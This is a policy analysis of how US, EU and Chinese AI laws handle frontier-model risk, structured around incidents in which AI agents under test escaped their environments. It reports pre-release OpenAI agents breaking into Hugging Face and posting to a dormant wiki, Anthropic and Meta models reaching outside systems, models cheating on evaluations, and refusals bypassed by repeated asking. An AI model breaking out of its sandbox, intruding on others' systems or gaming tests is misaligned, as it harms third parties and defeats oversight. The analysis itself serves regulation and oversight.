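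California Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into OpenAI. He may have additional authority because OpenAI made binding security commitments to his office when it restructured in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Other developers haven't necessarily made such commitments, so this would be a weak basis for regulating the industry.

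Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill's duty to report autonomous behaviour applied even without deception or injury. But it applied only if there was a demonstrable increase in risk, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection. The bill also required developers to assess a model before using it, but not before using it for evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing.

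### The same facts under EU law

The EU's AI Act is unclear on whether it covers a model that is never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* interprets Article 55's duties as beginning when a provider puts a model on the market, which would exclude the prototype.

GPT-5.6 Sol might close part of that gap. In its July statement, OpenAI contrasts Sol with the "pre-release" model, which suggests customers already had access to Sol. OpenAI also says that Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI was offering Sol in the EU by then, the Commission could argue that a covered model had taken part, even though the version under test had weaker safeguards than the one on sale.

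The Commission would then have to show that this was a "serious incident". The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, covers harms to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment. The Code of Practice's reporting deadlines cover the same harms, but the Act's definition doesn't list a cybersecurity breach as such.

Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face would probably not count as critical infrastructure. Stolen personal data might involve fundamental rights, but Lindsay told the California hearing that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. It is debatable whether repairing the affected systems amounted to "serious harm to property". Under the Act alone, the answer is about as uncertain as it is in California.

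The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due by 25 July. Commission officials say OpenAI told them about the break-in before it became public, which would be within that period, but a conversation may not count as a formal report.

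The Commission also expects more detail than California does. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" in such reports about the measures they intend to take. In July, Commission officials had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation. Since 2 August they have been able to seek technical records, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

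### The use-specific statutes

None of the laws on deepfakes, health care, training data or watermarks would have required OpenAI to prevent the break-in or report it. The deepfake and health care laws did not apply because the agents made no intimate images and treated no patients. California's training-data law applies when a developer offers a system to the public, and OpenAI never offered the prototype to anyone. The attack also involved no pictures, so a requirement to watermark them would have made no difference.

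Computer crime laws cover break-ins, but they are hard to apply to one that no human intended. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", which could lead to an indictment or sanctions.

Older laws may have required more of Hugging Face, the victim, than of OpenAI, the developer. California's data breach law would have required Hugging Face to notify Californians if the agents had taken their protected personal information. No American AI statute clearly required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, the state or anyone else that its models had carried out the break-in.

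### More break-ins, disclosed voluntarily

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its test logs. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models entered the systems of real organisations. An outside vendor had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and the organisations had names very similar to those of the practice targets. The models used basic techniques and, in Guru's account, believed they were still doing the exercise.

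These cases would be even harder to report under SB 53 than OpenAI's. The models broke into three organisations, but if Guru's account is right, they didn't deceive Anthropic, so the incidents don't meet the first element of the fourth category. One of the models also wasn't a frontier model, and the statute encourages but doesn't require reports about such models. A definition that depends on deception can miss an intrusion caused by an ordinary configuration error, even if the damage is the same.

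Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it announced that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted material to GitHub, a site for sharing code. KQED rightly cautioned that other developers' silence doesn't prove they have had no similar incidents.

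These disclosures are the best evidence against a broader mandate. OpenAI identified itself a day after connecting its model to the attack, when Hugging Face still didn't know whose model was responsible. It later published a technical report that included the warnings it had missed. It also let METR and Redwood examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's public account led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, which a confidential report to a state office would not have done. Companies may also look less hard for problems if they expect every mandatory report to bring a fine or bad publicity.

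But voluntary disclosure lets the company decide what outsiders may examine. METR and Redwood could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem. A regulator would most need those facts to judge whether the company had been careless. Mission Local reported that members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records with little success.

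The episode on the German-language wiki is a stronger counterexample. OpenAI's agents used the dormant site for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers revealed this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had reportedly learned of it. The Next Web notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, even under the EU's Code. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in quickly, but in that case the victim had already announced an attack.

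### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that developers would monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and improve cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

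OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without anyone having to argue about whether it involved deception or catastrophe. It would probably also cover Anthropic's three cases, if the systems held confidential information. The word "could" is useful because conduct can qualify before it causes actual damage.

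The proposal would still miss some of the warnings. In late May an agent reached the internet from inside OpenAI's research network, but that alone did not threaten another company's secrets. The posts on the wiki might not qualify either, since a dormant public site holds little confidential information. An amendment limited to third-party harm would therefore leave the state unaware that a developer was losing control of its own network.

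Some observers suspect that OpenAI also wants to burden its rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and monitoring could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He also accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young ones often cannot.

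The suspicion justifies drafting the duties carefully, but it is a weak reason to reject them. A short incident report costs very little, especially for a company that can afford a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Continuous monitoring is more expensive because other models have to read what the agents are doing. The legislature could require reports from every frontier developer and limit the monitoring duty to large ones, or to tests of dangerous skills. In late October, California lawmakers were still calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

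### Reporting before anyone is hurt

A rule that requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars in damage mostly covers events officials would hear of anyway. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when no harm has followed. They would also include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's security. Deception would be enough to require a report, but incidents without it could also qualify. They note that officials often need a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or whether risk has increased, so it makes little sense to require proof of either before a report is due.

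Such a broad rule could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and most of that cheating is harmless. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make early. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send brief notices of many incidents, and full accounts only of the serious ones or when officials ask. Less urgent events could go into periodic, anonymised reports. An agency would have the power to adjust the list as it learned which events mattered.

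They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because the short form doesn't cover how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the models had, or whether there had been earlier warnings. And they want states to be allowed to share more of the information they receive. A report on a model's hacking ability may be much more useful to federal security officials or Britain's AI Security Institute than to an emergency office in Illinois, but some state laws restrict sharing summaries about internal use.

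Better reporting rules would probably not have prevented the July attack by themselves. The people who saw the warnings in May and June didn't recognise their importance, so they wouldn't have known to report them. A simple trigger would help. If a law required a notice whenever a model under test gained internet access that its developer had meant to block, staff wouldn't have to decide whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

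Someone would still have to monitor the models. During the evaluations that led to the break-in, OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the system after studying the incident. Even so, it supports the part of OpenAI's request that would burden developers most, a duty to monitor models before release.

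## Models and activities that escape coverage

A duty to monitor models before release helps only if a law covers the developer. None of the American, European or Chinese rules covers everyone who could build, alter or run a dangerous model. The table shows where each regime's coverage stops. Its last column is for a comprehensive national law, one that binds developers of dangerous models from training onwards, whatever people later use the models for.

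| Gap | US state frontier laws | EU AI Act | China's filing rules | Would a comprehensive national law close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model trained with little compute | Not covered below 10^26 operations | Partly covered: the presumption starts at 10^25, and the Commission can designate smaller models | Public chatbots covered at any size, but with little testing for weapons | Mostly, if officials could add models because of their capabilities |
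| Model used only inside the company | Partly covered: large developers summarise their own assessments | Unclear | Not covered | Yes |
| Open-weight model after release | Copies not covered; most people who modify them aren't either | Much the same | Public services built on a copy need a filing or registration | Not for copies already published |
| Military and intelligence use | Lawful federal activity excluded | Exclusively military systems excluded | Not covered | Only if it also bound the government |
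| Foreign developer | Covered in some cases, but hard to enforce | Covered if the model is on the EU market | Covered if it serves the Chinese public | Only for models that enter the country |
| Harm spread over many small incidents | Mostly not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered, mainly for unlawful content | Largely, for reporting |

### Why lawmakers count compute

Compute became a legal test because it predicted ability fairly well. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of a text. Its average error falls smoothly as the developer adds data and compute, a pattern called a scaling law. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that this pattern let governments roughly forecast the next model's abilities and focus on the few companies able to pay for such a model.

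But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be inaccurate, and compute now predicts capability less reliably than it used to.

Much of the change comes from post-training, the work a developer does after pretraining, such as rewarding a model for solving problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New techniques then let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million and $2 million. The same saving would cut a run of about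 2 × 10^26 operations to about 2.2 × 10^25, so all three state laws would no longer cover the developer, even though its model would be equally capable.

In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, according to Epoch, a research group that tracks AI models.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and it can often solve harder problems if its user pays for more computing time. The thresholds count only training compute. Caputo doubts that the EU's phrase about compute "used for training" could cover this later compute without a very loose reading.

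Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, weakens the link further. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, mentions other ways to derive a cheap model from an expensive one, such as pruning, which removes less useful weights. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the legislature removed the clause. CSIS thinks legislators probably realised that some other technique could produce small, powerful models that the clause would miss.

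Better training algorithms have a similar effect across the whole industry. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 tried to account for them by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill replaced that test with the $100 million cost minimum, which would have exempted more and more models as computing became cheaper.

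A specialised model that was very good at redesigning viruses could fall below every current compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. None of the three state laws has an equivalent. Epoch AI searched for biology models above even the EU's threshold of 10^25 and found none.

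Compute is still a useful measure. Epoch expected the savings of 2025 to be temporary, because developers would soon exhaust the cheap gains from post-training and return to larger runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. A compute threshold still identifies most of the companies likely to reach a new dangerous ability first, but it is much worse at identifying those that reach the same ability a year later for a tenth of the cost.

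### Nobody knows how many models are covered

Epoch's most recent detailed list contains 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. Its newest models date from around mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch labels speculative.

CSIS, also using Epoch's data, counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. But Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the states' threshold.

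The counts disagree because developers seldom publish their models' training compute. Epoch often has to infer it from a model's test scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that much, the true figure would be about 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. A state official without access to the company's records would have the same difficulty.

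The number of models above fixed compute thresholds will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. For the EU's threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Both forecasts were made when few models had crossed either threshold, so their exact numbers are unreliable. But a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and it will miss frontier models trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

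Maldonado, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would measure the right thing, but a developer couldn't be sure whether the law covered it until it had trained and tested the model. Small companies would have to pay for tests just to learn that they were exempt.

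It would probably be better to keep compute as a first filter and let officials add particular models below the threshold, as the EU does. California considered something similar, but according to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The Department of Technology still reviews the definitions each year, and it must favour ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. These are good criteria, but they will tend to lead the department back to compute.

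### Three developers under the same laws

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each offer a chatbot to the public in California, New York, Illinois, the EU and China. Alder trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $10 billion last year. Birch used 5 × 10^25 operations and had revenue of $200 million. Cedar downloaded an open-weight model that another company had trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and used 10^22 more to modify it.

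Alder has duties in the US, the EU and China. In California it is a large frontier developer, so it must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, report critical safety incidents and protect safety staff who raise concerns. New York and Illinois will add their own versions of these duties from January 2027, and Illinois will require a framework and an annual audit from 2028. In the EU, Alder must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. In China it must complete the national filing before launch.

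No state frontier law covers Birch, because its model used half the compute threshold in those laws. A company with Alder's billions in revenue would be equally exempt for the same model. In the EU, however, Birch has the same duties as Alder, because its model used five times the European threshold. It can escape them only by persuading the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Birch is therefore legally required to test its chatbot for weapons advice only if it does business in Europe. China requires the same filing from Birch as from Alder.

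If Birch tripled its compute to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, it would become a frontier developer in the three states, but not a large one. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it still wouldn't need a plan for preventing a catastrophe.

Cedar has the fewest duties. The EU's guidelines would treat it as the provider of a new model only if its changes took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, 2,000 times what Cedar used. Cedar must tell Europeans that they are talking to an AI, and it needs a filing or a registration in China. But if its modification removed the safeguards against weapons advice, neither Article 55 nor any American frontier law would require it to test the result.

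The answer is less clear if the downloaded model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. California counts compute from both the original training run and later changes in deciding whether a model is a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, according to the text on AGORA. Cedar used only a small fraction of that, so the natural reading is that it remains exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine says New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other people's models, which leaves unclear whether it covers a company that retrains them.

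### Models that build the next models

Much of the law does not cover internal use because legislators usually attached duties to products. The state laws do cover it, but only by requiring large developers to send regular summaries of whatever assessments they make.

Those summaries may be too infrequent to keep up with how companies now use their models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, use would grow eightfold between one quarterly summary and the next. This figure doesn't measure danger, and most of the work is presumably ordinary programming. But the July break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so internal models can harm outsiders.

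Automated AI research makes the gap more serious. If models design experiments and write the code for their successors, a flaw in one model could pass to the next before anyone outside the company has seen either. A compute threshold could also miss some of this work because it applies to each model separately. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. A company could run thousands of automated experiments, each far below 10^26 operations, and learn how to build something dangerous without any of them triggering a legal duty.

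SB 1047 contained the most useful fix, a duty to assess a model before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. A new law could add a minimum schedule for repeating the assessment and require prompt notice when models take over a substantial part of a developer's research. The main drawback is delay, because developers constantly produce new versions and a full assessment of each would hold up harmless work. The law would therefore need lighter checks for small changes. It would also have to cover dangerous evaluations, which SB 1047 exempted from the prior assessment.

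### Open weights after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is nobody through whom the law can control them. Most people who modify the copies are in the same position as Cedar.

This matters because open models trail the best closed ones by only months. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that their hacking skills matched those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch, using a different measure, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

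DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. AISI warns that its results don't show how far open models lag in other fields, so the gap for biological weapons could be wider or narrower.

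A model with published weights can also become more capable after release. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and every improvement came from post-training. Another company with the weights, good data and enough skill might make similar gains. A test on the day of release therefore gives only a minimum estimate of what people will eventually be able to do with the model.

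Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and they let researchers study how the model works. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. In the same article, Papadatos, a critic of open release, argued that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders.

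The most promising rule would require developers, before publishing a model's weights, to test the model with its safeguards removed, allow for later improvement and keep the weights private if the result was too dangerous. Most open models would pass and stay open. The rule would restrict the strongest ones, whose users would lose privacy and independence, and a ban on publishing weights could face a First Amendment challenge in the United States. The rule wouldn't affect models already online. As of August, the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly didn't cover open ones.

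### Soldiers and spies

Governments have mostly exempted themselves. The state laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If such a contract required secrecy about a model, the developer could argue that it need not publish a report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, only an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body can be a developer, so the law would not cover a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model. The EU leaves national security to its member states, and an army's internal system isn't a public service under China's filing rules.

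The exemptions cover a growing business. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies keep their ordinary duties for the models they sell to other customers. But a version adapted for military work may have fewer safeguards and more access to sensitive networks, and losing control of it could be worse than losing control of a public chatbot.

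States can do little about federal use of AI, because the US Constitution sharply limits their power to regulate federal operations. Congress could require independent testers with security clearances to examine military models and report to its intelligence and armed services committees. That would slow some deployments, and the public would have to trust people whose findings it couldn't read. Independent testing would still be better than letting each agency check itself, since an accidental release of a pathogen or a computer worm would be just as harmful if a military model caused it.

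### Developers in other countries

A state can usually regulate a foreign company only if the company has some connection with it. New York's law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk-management publisher. A laboratory in Beijing that sold access to New Yorkers could therefore have duties under the law. If the laboratory instead put the weights online and an American company ran them on its own servers, the model would be operating in New York, but the laboratory might have no staff or money there, and the American company wouldn't be a frontier developer.

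The compute threshold may exempt the foreign developer anyway. Epoch estimated that GLM-4-Plus, an older model from Z.ai, took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold but well below the states' threshold of 10^26. CAISI judged the much newer GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 with fewer than 10^26 operations, all three states would treat the American and Chinese models differently despite their similar abilities.

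The EU has the broadest rule because it covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market. China's filing requirement doesn't apply to a developer that serves only customers abroad. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model, sell it only outside China and the EU, and have no clear duty under either regime to test it for catastrophic risks.

A legislature could, for instance, let cloud companies host a very capable foreign model only if its developer, or someone else, had published adequate safety tests. Importers of toys and machinery have long had comparable duties. The burden on hosts would be considerable, since they would have to judge models they didn't build, and many would drop useful ones rather than take the risk. The rule also wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the weights and running them privately.

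### Damage in small pieces

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk counts only the harm from a "single incident". Suppose criminals use one model to attack 400 hospitals separately, and each hospital loses $5 million. The total is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion damage threshold, but no single attack comes close to it. The laws might not cover these attacks anyway if people directed the model throughout.

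Low prices make this kind of campaign more plausible. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude, and may only need to breach poorly defended targets.

So far the evidence of widespread harm to individuals is weak. Polls by Epoch and Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls would miss many attacks on companies and might miss a small increase among individuals.

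The EU's Code of Practice handles scattered harm better because developers may have to report even a single death. An American law could let officials add together related incidents involving the same model over a year, or require developers to summarise patterns of misuse. Attributing incidents to a model would be difficult, because a hospital rarely knows which model an attacker used, and the maker of an open-weight model usually can't see what its users are doing. Developers would also have to watch their customers more closely to compile the summaries, which would leave those customers with less privacy.

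A frontier law should not cover every accumulation of small harms. Maldonado argues that discrimination and surveillance depend on how people use a system and that separate laws should deal with them. This argument is persuasive for a biased hiring tool, which the employer can fix or drop, but less persuasive for hundreds of attacks that exploit the same weakness in one model's safeguards, because only the model's developer can repair that weakness.

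### What would remain outside a comprehensive law

A well-written national law could cover Birch, internal models and most patterns of small incidents, because each involves a known company that the courts can reach. It could also bind Cedar if it covered modifications that remove safeguards, regardless of how much compute they used. An anonymous person who makes the same change at home would still be almost impossible to find. It would also be almost impossible to control weights published by a foreign laboratory, and a national law cannot bind another country's army.

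A national law therefore mostly delays the spread of abilities through open models. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and in its latest tests the lag for hacking was only four to seven months. Hospitals and power companies could use those months to fix the weaknesses that closed models find, if developers tell them promptly. There may be no equivalent of a software patch for biological weapons, so measures such as screening DNA orders would have to work even against someone using a model that no regulator has examined.

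## Penalties, inspections and the power to stop a model

A frontier law can cover a developer without giving it much reason to comply. The law's effect depends largely on whether officials can see the company's documents, test the model themselves, require changes and keep a dangerous model off the market, and on what penalties the company would face for refusing. European, American and Chinese rules differ widely on these points.

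### Who can inspect a model and who can stop it

| Power | AI Office (EU) | California, under SB 53 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | AI Act, Article 91 | None in the act | Interim Measures on generative AI, Article 19 |
| Test the model | Article 92 | None in the act | During the filing process |
| Require changes | Article 93 | None in the act | Interim Measures, Article 21 |
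| Stop release or use | Article 93; interim orders in urgent cases | None in the act | Withhold the filing number; suspend the service under Article 21 |

Suppose the European Commission suspects that a company's chatbot can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It can first demand the company's test results. If the answers are inadequate, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, it can test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lets the Commission request the source code, the weights and every level of access that the company's employees have. Inspectors could then examine a version without safeguards. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would record their work. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and train the model to pass them.

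The Commission may hire outside experts for this, but it has to consider whether they had a contract with the developer in the previous 12 months. This check is sensible but awkward in such a small field, because the evaluators who know frontier models best, such as METR, learned much of what they know through agreements with the developers.

After testing a model, the European Commission can use its powers under *Article 93*. It may "request" that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", it may also request that the provider reduce the risk. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request.

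The implementing regulation lets the Commission issue an interim order keeping a model off the market, before any formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. The Commission adopted that regulation under provisions that let it set the procedure for evaluations and fines, so a company facing such an order would probably argue that procedural rules can't create a power to ban a product.

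These powers are also weaker against a model that was never on sale, because there is nothing to withdraw or recall. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the AI Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and is now using another. He suggested that regulators could require limits on internet access until the company deals with the safety problem. After an escape like the one in July, that would be more useful than a recall.

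California's SB 53 doesn't entitle the Office of Emergency Services to demand anything beyond what developers must send it, not even the unredacted version of a safety framework. The attorney general has general subpoena powers and could try to get an injunction under the state's unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, though this would be a new use of that law. Newsom has asked for advice on adding a shutdown power.

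New York and Illinois based their AI laws on the same template. Illinois officials can ask to see the independent auditor's report, but neither state can reject a developer's disclosure statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

The CAC has the simplest way to keep a public chatbot from launching, which is to leave its filing unfinished. After launch, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Officials can suspend a service if the provider commits a serious breach or refuses to correct a lesser one. But these powers apply only to public services, and the CAC would first have to discover the danger, which its standard tests barely cover.

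The fastest shutdown of 2026 resulted from an export-control letter from the US Commerce Department, which is not one of these regulators. Two of Anthropic's models went offline within hours.

### Fines measured in minutes

Under section 22757.15 of AGORA's text of SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $128,000 a minute. The table shows how long the company would take to earn various maximum fines at that rate.

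| Breach | Maximum fine | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| A repeat violation of New York's RAISE Act | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| A year without watermarks in California | $1.825 million | 14 minutes |
| Gravest breaches of China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | 11 minutes |
| Breach of the EU's rules on general-purpose models | 3 percent of yearly turnover | 11 days |
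| Breach of the EU's nudification ban | 7 percent of yearly turnover | 26 days |

California and the EU each have a use-specific law with a higher maximum penalty than their frontier law. Unlike the watermark act, California's frontier law, SB 53, doesn't say whether each day of a violation counts separately. A company that ignores its framework for 100 days may have committed one violation or 100, so the maximum penalty under SB 53 is uncertain. The EU set its highest fines for prohibited practices, which did not originally include anything a general-purpose model does by itself.

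The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine as a percentage of a company's turnover in the preceding financial year. At Anthropic's current rate of revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion. But Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would allow a fine of about $168 million in 2026, so the maximum lags well behind the current revenue of a company that grows this fast.

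Article 101 also requires the Commission to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same 3 percent maximum applies to a company that refuses access to a model or gives misleading answers, so a developer gains little by hiding a bad test result from inspectors. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

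China's personal-information law allows fines of up to 5 percent of turnover, but only for mishandling personal data. For a Chinese developer, having its chatbot suspended would usually be a much greater threat than any fine under the Cybersecurity Law.

### What a fine can deter

A company that thinks only about money will obey a rule if obeying costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose an incident report takes $50,000 of staff time, and a company that stays silent has a one-in-ten chance of paying California's $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100,000, so the company would save money by filing, which shows that a small fine can work when the duty is cheap to meet.

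If proper safeguards would delay a launch and cost the company $200 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to adopt them, even if it were certain to pay. A $2 billion fine would, if the company thought it had more than about a 10% chance of paying. So the EU's maximum fine could affect a release decision, while California's could hardly do so by itself.

Neither amount is close to the damage a catastrophe could do. An epidemic that cost $1 trillion would do 500 times as much damage as the largest of these fines. It would probably also ruin the company that helped cause it, so a fine would add almost nothing to what its executives already had to fear. A penalty that applies only after a disaster also does little to deter executives from releasing a dangerous model, because those who do so mostly think the disaster won't happen or know that a competitor is about to release something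 similar.

Fines are more useful for enforcing earlier steps, such as testing, securing the weights, answering inspectors and reporting escapes, which officials can check before anyone is hurt. When obeying is very expensive, as with holding back a finished model, a power to stop the release is more dependable than a fine because the company can't decide that the fine is worth paying.

This calculation leaves out some costs. A public finding that a developer broke its safety promises could frighten customers and investors, and might help people who later sued it for negligence. A company preparing to sell shares would have particular reason to worry. These effects may well matter more to a large developer than $1 million, but they depend on an investigation whose result becomes public.

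### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute over whether a company had broken its own framework began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

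OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its tests had not shown that ability in the model. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

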